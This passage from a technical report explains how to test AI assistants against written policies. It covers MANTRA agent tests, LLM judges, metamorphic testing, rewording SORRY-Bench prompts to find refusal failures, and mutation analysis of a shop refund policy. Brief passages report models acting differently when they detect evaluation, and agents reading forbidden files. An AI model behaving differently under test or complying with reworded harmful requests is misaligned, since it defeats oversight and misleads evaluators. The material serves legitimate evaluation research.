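In the follow-up's evaluation, 54.0% of 372 access statements led to working code, 51.3% passed the permitted-access test and 53.2% passed the denied-access test. Nearly all the working code passed both tests, and the large gap between the two pass rates had almost disappeared. The repairs probably helped, but the follow-up also changed how the system writes the code and accepted a smaller share of the statements, so the repairs' contribution is unknown.

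These repairs can also hide errors, because they take the conditions from the code under test rather than from the policy. Suppose the shop's rule engine wrongly required a receipt for every return. A refund test without a receipt would fail, but the repair would add a receipt and the test would pass. If the code instead lacked the 30-day limit, a test that expects a refusal on day 45 would correctly fail, because the code would grant the refund. The repair would then change another value, such as making the jacket worn, as if the test were at fault, and the engine would refuse as expected.

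The follow-up partly guards against this by searching the original text for phrases about ownership or status, such as "their own records" or "pending", and reporting a problem if the code has no matching condition. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also plan to separate test generation from policy generation. A tester can avoid the problem by repairing each case against a formula that a person has checked. The repair must also leave each refusal with a single cause, or the case may duplicate another.

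### MANTRA's cross-check

An agent that can issue refunds has to follow a procedure as well as reach the right decision. For instance, it may have to look up the order before it pays. *MANTRA* generates test cases for such an agent from a procedural manual and a list of the agent's tools. It checks the expected behaviour in each case against a separately written model of the procedure.

The method first divides the manual into passages and has a language model add links where one passage refers to another. It then picks small groups of linked passages, favouring those it has used least. Using linked passages keeps the tasks coherent. When the researchers instead chose passages at random from an airline safety manual, one sample combined bomb handling, loss of cabin pressure and preparations for landing, and the resulting task was contrived.

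For each group of passages, a language model writes four tasks and records the values they depend on. Some values are in a database that the agent can query, and the model must include the rest in the task. In one example, the agent must supply an employee with a monitor. The agent learns from the request that no purchase order exists yet, but has to check the database to find out that the monitor is in stock.

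The language model then writes checks on the agent's tool calls. A check can require a call, forbid one, or require one call to come before another. In the monitor example, the agent must check the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, and must not create a purchase order. An ordinary program can apply these checks to the record of an agent's tool calls.

In a separate step, the language model writes a model of the procedure, which states when each tool may be used and what each call changes. An SMT solver then looks for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the procedure disagree. It found one for an early version of the monitor task, where the checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign a worker but did not specify the order. In the sequence it found, the agent assigned the worker first, which passed all the checks but broke the procedure. The language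 model then added the missing order.

For each check, the solver also looks for a sequence that follows the procedure and passes every other check but fails this one. If such a sequence exists, the check may be too strict, and the language model decides whether to remove it. During repairs, the model may also find that the procedure is wrong rather than the checks. Because all four tasks from one group of passages share a procedure, the method first looks for a fault in the procedure that could explain several disagreements. It allows up to five rounds of repairs before referring a case to a person.

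### What MANTRA kept and discarded

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to generate 703 cases in six domains. Of these, 297 passed both searches. People inspected all 297, corrected some of the checks and removed 12 cases, which left 285.

The yield varied by domain, but the published figures conflict. The final case counts in the table of yields don't match the counts implied by the tested models' reported success rates. For example, a 68.3% success rate on the cabin safety tasks is possible with 63 cases (43 successes) but not with the 43 cases listed in the table.

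| Domain | Generated | Final, from the yield table | Final, from the success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office operations | 166 | 63 | 47 |
| Medical procedures from a video game | 162 | 47 | 43 |
| Cabin safety | 164 | 43 | 63 |
| Retail | 75 | 44 | 57 |
| Airline customer service | 80 | 57 | 44 |
| Telecom | 56 | 31 | 31 |
| Total | 703 | 285 | 285 |

In both sets of counts, the retail, airline and telecom domains kept a larger share of their cases than the other three domains. Together they kept 132 of 211 cases (63%), while the other three kept 153 of 492 (31%). The first three came from τ-bench, an existing benchmark for customer-service agents that already included their tools and databases. The researchers had to build these for the other three, which may explain some of the difference.

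No human reviewed the 406 cases that did not pass both searches, although the method provides an interface for doing so. The researchers observed that unresolved disagreements arose mainly where the manual was ambiguous. The final suite may therefore have fewer cases on ambiguous passages, which are often the ones a policy's author most needs to see tested. The method counts a passage as covered when it selects the passage, even if all the cases based on it are later discarded. A case also need not exercise every condition and exception in its passage. To state the final suite's coverage, a tester has to recount at the end, checking which conditions and exceptions the remaining cases exercise.

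The human inspection found several faults that the solver could not detect:

- Some checks expected city names in a flight booking, although the booking tool required airport codes.
- Others accepted only one exact spelling of a delivery address, so "United Kingdom" would fail where the check had "UK".
- A check for a diabetic patient accepted only cookies, because the passage listing other suitable foods was missing from the sample.
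- Some tasks came from introductory text and required nothing of interest.

The solver cannot detect these faults because none of them makes the checks and the procedure disagree. It tests only whether two interpretations of the selected passages are consistent, so people still have to judge whether a case is valid. The researchers report no case in which the language model made the same mistake in both the checks and the procedure.

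Even one of their showcase examples may have a wrong label. The request asks the agent to give a patient eye drops for irritation. An inspection reveals a faint glow, which the manual lists as a sign of radiation poisoning, so the agent should ignore the suggested treatment. The quoted passage prescribes anti-radiation medication, but the printed check requires bed rest, so an agent that followed the passage would fail.

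### How six models did on the MANTRA cases

The researchers ran six models five times on each of the 285 tasks. Four were small open models, such as Qwen3.6 with 36 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.6 did best overall. Retail was generally the hardest domain, and every model except Qwen3.6 succeeded in only 28% to 42% of attempts there. Results also varied between runs. The open model GPT-OSS completed 61.4% of the retail tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 19.3% all five times.

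The models failed 10,895 individual checks. In 58% of these, the agent never made a required call with the right details, and in another 18% it never made the call that had to come before or after another. Forbidden calls accounted for 20%, and calls in the wrong order for 2%. The missing calls were mostly lookups. In one retail task, a customer asked to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. Qwen3.6 looked up the details and left the order alone in all five runs. Two smaller models tried to change the order straight after a single lookup, and failed every time.

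That task shows why it can be useful to leave a value out of the message. If the customer had said that the order was closed, the models might have refused the change without checking, and a test that checked only the final decision would have missed the skipped lookups.

*MANTRA* does not certify that an agent complies with the whole manual. It works only for agents that act through a defined set of tools, and it can miss disagreements that appear only after more than 16 calls. The manuals were all in English. None of the six models reached very high compliance, which the researchers say might change with stronger models. The approach would suit the shop's refund agent if the duty to look up an order were written down, but it would not help with a requirement that depends on what the agent says. The cabin safety manual, for instance, forbids telling passengers about a bomb threat. A check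 that banned all announcements would be too broad, and the agent could get around a check that banned a single sentence by wording the warning differently.

### Messages that sound like customers

Real messages are better models for test cases than the policy text. Customers describe a split seam or a kettle that won't turn on and leave the shop to decide whether it is a defect. They give facts in an unhelpful order, leave some out and add irrelevant ones. A tester can show the writer old messages, with personal details removed, and use the covering array of circumstances to vary the tone, length and number of messages. Each change can introduce one of the faults above, so the second reader should check the final wording rather than the first draft.

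Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that such awareness shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. A suite of similar-looking cases may therefore measure how models behave in tests rather than in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations.

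## Deciding whether a response complies

Suppose a customer asks to return the final-sale jacket with the broken zip, and the shop's assistant replies, "I'm so sorry! I've passed this to our team, who will make it right." The policy requires a refund, but the reply doesn't show whether the customer will get one. Testers call the difficulty of getting a reliable verdict the oracle problem.

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as them. They distinguish how an oracle computes a verdict from what a tester could cite to defend it. The term "LLM as a judge" describes only how the verdict is computed. If the judge has the refund policy, the tester can cite the policy's last sentence, but if the judge is only asked whether the reply is correct, the verdict depends on whatever the model learned about refunds in training.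 Just over half of the studies used no specification. A policy tester always has one, so the main choice is how much interpretation to allow between the policy and the verdict. It is usually better to allow less, as long as the oracle can still check the rule.

### Exact checks on actions and fields

If the assistant can issue refunds, a program can check the order database to see whether it did. *MANTRA*'s checks on tool calls work similarly. If the assistant only gives advice, the tester can instruct it to end each reply with "refund", "no refund" or "more information needed", although this instruction may slightly change its behaviour.

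In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran airline and retail agents through 2,160 simulated customer conversations and applied a simple check, comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations by hand and confirmed 11 in which the agent made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify. The check caught all 11, while a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini passed all of them, whether or not it was given the policy text.

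The check doesn't cover what the agent changed. The two people found 53 conversations in which the agent's decision to change the data, or leave it alone, was wrong, and the check caught only 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a change that was due but got its content or timing wrong. Comparing the whole database with the expected final state caught 40 of the 53, but it requires the tester to specify that state for every task. For the shop, a useful compromise is to check the order number, the amount and the recipient as well as the decision, so that a $400 refund for a $40 kettle fails.

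Deterministic checks can cover more of a policy than its wording suggests. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a flight-booking agent against 20 rules and wrote deterministic checks for 16 of them. At first they used a language model to help judge the other four, including whether the agent had obtained explicit confirmation. After a study with human labels, they rescored all their results with deterministic checks.

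### Outcomes computed from the rule

An exact check needs an expected value, and the refund formula supplies one for each abstract case. *NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to rules with explicit priorities. In one example, apprentices may not enter an archive, people on an emergency rescue may, and the rescue rule takes priority. Alice is an apprentice on a rescue, so a solver that uses no language model returns "permitted", along with the rule that decided the case and the rule it overrode.

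Because a policy usually has only two or three outcomes, a system can easily reach the right one for the wrong reason. After Zhang trained a small model on final answers alone, its answers were all correct, but it scored zero when it had to reject a wrong answer and identify the error. That score may be partly due to an output format the model hadn't been trained on. Still, an assistant that approves every request would also pass the toaster case, and a reviewer couldn't tell why from the label alone.

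### Relations between paired cases

Testers can learn more by changing one detail of a case and comparing the two responses. This is called metamorphic testing. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown. A metamorphic relation has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If the inputs x₁ and x₂ satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the system's outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must satisfy the relation Rₒ.

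Two relations are the most useful for testing a policy. The first is that an irrelevant change, such as making the jacket blue instead of green, must not alter the outcome, as in CheckList's invariance tests. The second is that a decisive change must alter it. The two cases in each independence pair of an MC/DC suite differ by a decisive change, so the five-case refund suite already contains four such pairs.

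Changing an irrelevant detail can test rules that the shop has not yet settled. Whatever the shop decides about a kettle that fails after six years, a black kettle and a white one should get the same answer. But this test misses errors that an assistant makes consistently. An assistant that treats the final-sale ban as absolute refuses a refund for the broken toaster whether the customer is polite or angry. The decisive pair 0111 and 1111 exposes this error, because adding the defect should turn a refusal into a refund.

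In *HOLogicBench*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied both relations to 250 problems about legal and expense rules, with answers verified by a proof checker. Each problem had one variant with a decisive change and one with an irrelevant change. They tested two configurations of MiniMax-M3 and one of GLM-5.3-Flash. When a model had answered the original problem correctly, it gave a wrong answer after 13% to 24% of the decisive changes, and it changed its answer or failed to respond after 23% to 34% of the irrelevant ones. The models answered 55% to 58% of the original problems correctly, but answered all three versions correctly for 38% to 48% of the problems.

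*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a larger study, shows how often the relations give wrong results. It covers about 560,000 paired tests on three models from 2023 and 2024. People who inspected a sample of the violations judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was the change made to the input. One misspelling, for instance, turned "capital" into "apitpul", so the question may no longer have been the same. In about 27% of all tests, the relation held although the answer to the original question was wrong. A tester who has a computed outcome should therefore also check the answer against it, and use the relation to help explain a failure.

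### A language model as judge

Some rules can't be checked by looking at a database. If the shop requires the assistant to explain every refusal courteously, a person or a program has to read the reply.

A judge's consistency is little evidence that its verdicts are correct. In Im's main experiment, the judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it read them twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed. The benchmark's scoring also contains mistakes, but it matched the human labels for task correctness about 82% of the time, compared with about 58% for the judge.

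GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, made different errors. Without the policy text, it passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy text, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered fully correct. A test using only known violations would have missed those 40 errors.

Judges handle narrow questions better than broad ones. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that judges and people agreed strongly on whether an agent had read a forbidden file or damaged its environment. They agreed less on whether the agent had followed its instructions, a judgment that required tracking every action through a long log. The shop could ask its judge "Does the reply give a reason for the refusal?" instead of "Does the reply comply with the policy?"

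Raw agreement can also overstate how well two oracles agree. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a computed check with a judge on whether the agent's tool results supported its answer in 1,917 agent records. The two agreed 77.6% of the time. But the check found support for only 20.9% of the answers and the judge for 6.4%, so two unrelated oracles with those rates would agree about 75% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.09.

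### How the wording of the policy affects a judge

A judge's verdict should depend on what the policy requires, and the same requirements in different words should give the same verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, turn this idea into three principles:

- Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change verdicts.
- Making a policy more lenient should change verdicts, and almost always from "unsafe" to "safe".
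- Any remaining instability should be concentrated in cases that people also find ambiguous.

Weng and colleagues took 500 records of agent behaviour from two public benchmarks. One benchmark, ASSEBench, has human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard, and they treated a record as ambiguous if the two labels differed. They tested GPT-5.4-mini as a judge on all 500 records and other judges on subsets. A language model rewrote a standard safety policy by rearranging its sentences, substituting words of equal force, or moving its exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved six properties, including the scope, the exceptions and the level of risk that counts as a violation.

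Judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt, so Weng and colleagues also ran the identical prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed. The middle two columns below show the changes above this baseline, in percentage points.

| Judge | Identical prompt | All equivalent rewrites | Exceptions moved | Strict policy made lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | +1.1 | +2.7 | 61.5% |
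| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +3.6 | +6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | +3.5 | +9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | +7.6 | +6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

The excess over all equivalent rewrites was statistically significant for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. The abstract gives 9.1% as the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite, but the detailed results include an effect of 10.4% for Gemini when only the sentence structure changed.

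When the policy became more lenient, all but one of the changed verdicts went in the expected direction, so the judges respond to a policy's content. Real changes altered several times as many verdicts as cosmetic ones, which doesn't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to both with comparable strength. Their narrower finding that the placement of exceptions in a policy can change the verdict matters more for policy testing.

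Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts came from unambiguous records judged under equivalent rewrites of the policy. Weng and colleagues call this share an upper bound, because moving an exception may make a different duty more prominent. The share also includes ordinary variation between runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 31% even though rewording caused no excess changes.

The ranking of the judges depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four smaller judges under the first policy and the least steady under a second one, so a shop should test its judge with its own policy. It could move the rule on defective items to the front, state that this rule overrides the final-sale ban, and have the judge reread the same replies. It should also rerun the original prompt, so that it doesn't mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the wording.

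### Human review

All these comparisons use human judgments as the reference, but people also disagree with each other, particularly about policy. Im's two annotators agreed on whether the agent handled the task correctly in 84% of conversations, but on whether it complied with the policy in only 65%. They then decided to judge compliance by the final state, ignoring mistakes the agent had corrected. Agreement on compliance rose to 74%, with a kappa of only 0.31.

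*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports better agreement on 30 runs from another benchmark. Two annotators agreed on 27 of them, with a kappa of 0.52. A committee of three language models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, matched the final human verdict on 24 runs but found only one of the five violations that people had found. Five is a small number, but the example shows why a tester should count missed violations separately from overall agreement.

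The shop can't have people read every reply, but two people can check the judge by independently labeling a sample of replies without seeing its verdicts. They can also review every failure that would lead to a change in the system. If they disagree because they read the policy differently, the shop needs to clarify the policy before it can score that case.

### Matching the oracle to the rule

One policy often needs several oracles. If the shop's policy also covered the assistant's manner and its handling of doubtful cases, a tester might divide the work like this:

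| Rule | Suitable oracle |
|---|---|
| Look up the order before issuing a refund | Exact check on the order of tool calls |
| Refund a defective item in any case | Outcome computed from the formula, compared with the refund record |
| Treat customers alike in every language | Paired cases, plus the computed outcome |
| Give a reason for every refusal | A judge with one narrow question, checked against human labels |
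| Use discretion with long-standing customers | Human review, after the shop has agreed on examples |

The assistant's words and actions may need separate checks. An assistant could tell a customer that a refund is on its way and never issue it, or issue the refund and tell the customer that the policy forbids one.

### LEST and the claims in system cards

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of oracle can affect a result. Their method, LEST, takes its specification from the safety claims in a model's system card, the document in which a developer describes the model's behaviour and testing. They used the cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and looked at three subjects: self-harm and mental health, violent or otherwise harmful content, and bias.

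A program extracted 178 candidate statements, and three researchers identified 56 of them as claims about the models. Of these, 29 could be tested by sending prompts and reading the responses. The other 27 mostly concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat, and six described a component, such as a filter, on its own.

The researchers then looked for prompts that would test each claim. They selected 97 from SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse. A prompt on the same subject as a claim counted only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that the response would be evidence about the claim. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had such a prompt. A benchmark can therefore contain many prompts about self-harm without testing what a system card says about it.

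Each model refused more than 95% of the original prompts. LEST then reworded the prompts with seven kinds of edit, such as replacing a word with a synonym, paraphrasing the request or changing the group of people it mentions. Automatic filters removed ungrammatical, unnatural and near-duplicate versions, and most of those whose meaning had changed. The researchers ran the remaining 1,836 reworded prompts on both models. Three automatic classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal. They flagged 312 apparent failures, in which a model had refused the original prompt but complied with a reworded one.

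People confirmed 19 of the 312 cases, or 6.1%. In 159 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so answering was not a failure. In another 65, the intent was unclear or disputed. The researchers checked the responses in the 135 cases where the intent was preserved or unclear, and found that 94 did not really comply with the request.

The error was hard to notice for two reasons. First, the reworded prompts looked sound overall, because 89% of a separate sample of 150 kept the harmful intent. Only 28% of the apparent failures did. A prompt that has become harmless is much more likely to get an answer, so searching for failures also collects broken tests. Testers should therefore check the failing cases directly rather than rely on the error rate of the whole suite. Second, the apparent failures were mostly repeatable. When the researchers ran the 312 prompts four more times, the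 classifiers again labelled about 80% of the responses as compliant, but this doesn't show that the tests were valid.

### When refusal is the wrong oracle

The researchers judged refusal to be a suitable oracle for only 11 of the 29 testable claims. One of the remaining 18 is that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts. A harmful answer is consistent with that claim, so scoring it as a failure would reverse the result. Others concern whether a response is accurate or supportive, or how often something happens. A model that refused every request could still violate a claim that it supports people in distress.

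Nine of the 11 claims had a suitable prompt, and the 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of those nine. This result depends on how literally one reads the claims. One claim, from a discussion of a question-answering test for bias, was that the model's excessive caution did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Moshood and colleagues count a list of ethnic slurs as a counterexample, although the model produced it in response to a very different kind of request. The researchers agreed only moderately on where refusal was a suitable oracle, with a kappa of 0.46.

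For the remaining three claims, they report "no counterexample observed" rather than calling the claims verified. They list the two claims without a suitable prompt as "not covered", because the search for counterexamples to those claims had not begun. LEST had tried a limited set of prompts and seven kinds of edit, and people read only the responses that the classifiers had flagged, so they would have missed any real failure that the classifiers misclassified as a refusal.

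### How many times to run each case

The shop can make "no counterexample observed" more informative by stating how many times it looked. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses the toaster refund with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with n clean runs is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

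p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After five clean runs, the assistant could still be refusing almost half of customers with a broken toaster. For a larger number of clean runs, n, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. Each run must start a fresh conversation with the settings that customers will get, because a stored answer returned 60 times counts as only one run.

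These limits apply to one message in one wording. The same 60 runs could cover 60 different messages, and the tester can't do both on a fixed budget. For estimating average performance, new cases are usually the better investment. With M cases and R runs of each, the variance of the average is

B/M + W/(MR)

where B is the variance between cases and W is the variance between runs of the same case. If the total number of runs MR is fixed, the second term stays the same however the tester divides them, while more cases reduce the first.

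The size of this advantage depends on how strongly repeated runs of the same case agree. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of total variance due to differences between cases, and M cases run R times each are worth about MR/(1 + (R − 1)ρ) runs on separate cases. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports values of ρ from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. At those values, 60 runs made up of 12 cases run five times each would be worth only about 12 to 18 runs on separate cases.

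*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives similar advice for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so the paper recommends using all the available questions before varying the wording of the prompt. A tester who doesn't know how much the results vary can start by repeating some of the cases. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, use disagreements between such repeats to narrow the confidence interval when the results are stable.

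Besides estimating an average, a policy suite checks individual cases. The shop may need to know that the assistant almost never refuses a defective final-sale item, and 59 clean runs on other rules are little evidence of that. If the assistant fails on this case 10% of the time, five runs have only a 41% chance of revealing a failure. A sensible plan is to run every case once, then repeat those where an error would be serious or where exceptions interact. Varying the wording between repeats tests more than one message, but the limit in the table then applies to the average failure rate over wordings, and only if the tester draws the wordings at random.

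More runs can't correct a faulty oracle. If a judge misses half of the violations at random, 60 clean verdicts are still consistent with a failure rate of about 10%. If it misses the same kind of violation every time, as the GPT-4.1-mini judge did with the forbidden database changes, even thousands of clean verdicts put no upper bound on how often that failure occurs.

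## Checking the suite by changing the policy

A tester can use mutation analysis, introduced in the first section, to find out what a suite would miss. A suite kills a policy mutant, which is a changed version of the policy, if the change alters the required outcome of at least one of its test cases. If the mutant survives, a system that followed the changed policy would pass every test.

### From programs to policies

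The method was first used on programs. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, and called this the coupling effect. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues also assume that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is correct or close to correct. If both hold, a suite that detects every small fault should also detect most real ones. Testers call such a suite mutation-adequate, meaning that it kills every mutant that behaves differently from the original.

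Budd and Gopal (1985), in *Program Testing by Specification Mutation*, applied mutation to specifications instead of programs. This suits language models because a tester can't edit a model's refund logic but can easily edit the policy. It also helps with omissions, because a program that never checks for final-sale items has no line about them to change, while the policy has a sentence about them.

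*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) defines a widely used set of eleven mutation operators, or types of change, for XACML, a standard language for access control rules. Eight make part of a policy always apply or never apply. The other three reverse a rule's decision or change how the policy resolves conflicts.

Martin and Xie's experiment shows why exercising every rule isn't enough. For four of their example policies, 50 random requests exercised every rule but killed only 44% to 52% of the mutants. When they cut each set to between two and six requests that still exercised every rule, the share killed fell to between 31% and 45%. These percentages count any mutants that no request could kill, so they understate how good the sets were. Such mutants can't explain the fall, because they used the same mutants to test the full and reduced sets.

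### Operators for prose rules

The operators below suit rules written in ordinary language.

| Operator | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete an exception | Remove "Do not refund final-sale items" |
| Reverse precedence | "Refund a defective item unless it was on final sale" |
| Delete a rule | Remove "Refund an unused item returned within 30 days" |
| Swap "and" and "or" | "Refund an item that is unused or returned within 30 days" |
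| Drop a condition | "Refund an item returned within 30 days" |
| Shift a threshold | "Refund an unused item returned in fewer than 30 days" |
| Turn "may" into "must" | "The assistant must offer store credit for a late return" |

The refund policy contains no "may", so the last row assumes the shop has added the sentence "The assistant may offer store credit for a late return." This sentence lets the assistant either offer credit or not, so the tester has to record both responses as acceptable. The mutant allows only the offer, so a case about a late return kills it. If the tester had recorded only "offers credit", the original and the mutant would have the same expected outcome. The test would also fail an assistant that made no offer, even though the policy allows that response.

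Okun (2004) points out in *Specification Mutation for Test Generation and Analysis* that mutation operators differ in the number of mutants they produce and the coverage they achieve. A report of a mutation score therefore needs to list the operators used.

### Six refund mutants

The next table lists six changes to the refund policy, whose formula is D ∨ (W ∧ U ∧ ¬F). The digits give the values of D (defective), W (within 30 days), U (unused) and F (final sale). The third column lists every case whose required outcome changes, so a suite kills a mutant if it contains at least one of the cases in that mutant's row.

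| Mutant | Formula | Cases that kill it |
|---|---|---|
| Final sale beats defective | ¬F ∧ (D ∨ (W ∧ U)) | 1001, 1011, 1101, 1111 |
| Only defective items refunded | D | 0110 |
| Final-sale exception deleted | D ∨ (W ∧ U) | 0111 |
| "And" becomes "or" between W and U | D ∨ ((W ∨ U) ∧ ¬F) | 0010, 0100 |
| "Unused" dropped | D ∨ (W ∧ ¬F) | 0100 |
| Time limit dropped | D ∨ (U ∧ ¬F) | 0010 |

We can now compare three of the five-case suites from earlier sections. Two are the MC/DC suites, which share the cases 0110, 0010, 0100 and 0111. The fifth case is 1010 in one suite and 1111 in the other. The third is the pairwise suite of 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110.

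| Mutant | MC/DC ending in 1010 | Pairwise | MC/DC ending in 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final sale beats defective | survives | killed | killed |
| Only defective items refunded | killed | survives | killed |
| Final-sale exception deleted | killed | killed | killed |
| "And" becomes "or" | killed | survives | killed |
| "Unused" dropped | killed | survives | killed |
| Time limit dropped | killed | survives | killed |
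| Mutation score | 5/6 | 2/6 | 6/6 |

The pairwise suite does badly because it contains only one intact, regular-price item, a worn jacket returned late. The four surviving mutants all change how such items are treated, but they refuse the jacket, as the original policy does.

The four requests in the report's opening table kill four of the six mutants. As expected, they miss the mutant in which final sale overrides defective. They also miss the one without "unused", which is surprising at first because the table's kettle was used and returned on time, so dropping "unused" changes how the first sentence applies to it.

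*Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) gives three constraints that explain the miss. A test must reach the changed part of the policy, that part must give a different result from the original, and that difference must change the final decision. With "unused" dropped, the first sentence grants the kettle a refund that it didn't grant before. But the kettle is defective, so the shop owes the refund anyway and the final decision stays the same. The final decision does change for a worn jacket without a defect (0100).

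The same constraints explain why tests can easily miss changes of precedence. Precedence matters only when two conflicting rules apply to the same request. In the MC/DC suite ending in 1010, the final-sale ban and the rule on defective items never apply to the same case. Xu and colleagues cite experiments on access policies in which tests that exercised every rule killed 50% to 63.6% of the mutants, and MC/DC tests killed 97.7% to 100%. On some other policies, MC/DC tests killed as few as 50%. Those tests applied MC/DC to each expression in the policy separately, so they didn't have to include requests to which conflicting rules both apply.

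A perfect score also depends on which mutants the tester thought of. The tester could add a seventh mutant that refunds defective items only within 30 days. As an earlier section showed, the suite ending in 1111 misses this mutant and the suite ending in 1010 kills it. The first suite's score then falls from 6/6 to 6/7, and the second's rises from 5/6 to 6/7.

A better fifth case, found by looking at which cases kill each mutant, is a worn final-sale jacket with a broken zip, returned late (1001). It breaks every restriction that the assistant could wrongly apply to defective items. With this as the fifth case, the suite kills all seven mutants. The suite no longer has a pair of cases that differ only in D, but it still meets the masking version of MC/DC, which allows other conditions to differ. The drawback is that if the assistant refuses the refund on 1001, the tester needs further cases,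 such as 1111 and 1010, to find out which restriction it applied.

### Thresholds and equivalent mutants

Changing "within 30 days" to "fewer than 30 days" changes the meaning of W but not the formula. Only a case with an intact, unused, regular-price item returned on exactly day 30 can kill this mutant. Both MC/DC suites contain such a case, because their case 0110 is a jacket returned on that day. If the jacket had been returned on day 10, the case would still be 0110, but the mutant would survive. The tester therefore has to calculate outcomes from the dates in the written cases, not only from the four digits.

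Some mutants behave exactly like the original policy, so no test case can kill them. These are called equivalent mutants, and they don't count towards the mutation score. For example, suppose the changed policy begins "Refund an unused, intact item returned within 30 days." Adding "intact" has no effect, because defective items qualify under the policy's last sentence anyway.

So far, this section has covered nine mutants of the refund policy, one of them equivalent. The MC/DC suite ending in 1010 kills seven of the other eight, so its score is 7/8. Counting the equivalent mutant would lower the score to 7/9, even though no test could kill that mutant.

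Equivalent mutants are a serious problem for programs, because no algorithm can recognise them in every case. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad et al., 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of program mutants are equivalent. The share can be higher when a language model writes the mutants. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) reports a manual inspection of 381 such mutants, of which 137 (36%) were equivalent. In 93 mutants, the model had only added a comment, such as one describing a bug that didn't exist.

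Equivalence is easier to check for policies whose conditions have a limited number of values. A program can compare all sixteen outcomes of the refund policy with those of a mutant, and an SMT solver can check a larger formula. Ambiguous rules remain a problem. Deleting "in any case" from the refund policy allows the two readings described earlier, and only one of them is equivalent to the original, so the shop has to choose a reading before anyone can decide whether to count that mutant.

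An equivalent mutant can also point to a mistake in the policy. Martin and Xie note that reversing a rule's decision should always change some outcome, unless no request can reach the rule. In one of their policies, a rule had no effect because the policy contained an identical copy of it. A shop might find a duplicate rule like this after merging two old documents.

### Tests that detect several faults

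A tester doesn't need a separate case for every mutant. Kuhn (2011), in *Vulnerability Hierarchies in Access Control Configurations*, shows how to work out which tests also find other faults. For a policy P and a faulty copy P′, the expression P ⊕ P′ is true exactly where the two give different outcomes. If

P ⊕ P′ ⇒ P ⊕ P″

then every test that detects the fault in P′ also detects the one in P″. For example, only case 0100 reveals that "unused" is missing, and the same case reveals that "and" has become "or". Killing the mutant without "unused" therefore always kills the mutant with "or". The reverse isn't true, since 0010 also kills the mutant with "or".

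Kuhn applied this to the eight kinds of fault listed in the first section, which range from an added condition to a missing rule. Kuhn considered policies made up of several grants followed by "else deny", with "and" between the conditions of each grant. In such a policy, tests for two kinds of fault find all eight:

- A test for an added condition also detects a replaced condition, a condition that is always false, a reversed decision and a missing rule.
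- A test for a dropped condition also detects a condition that is always true and a negated condition.

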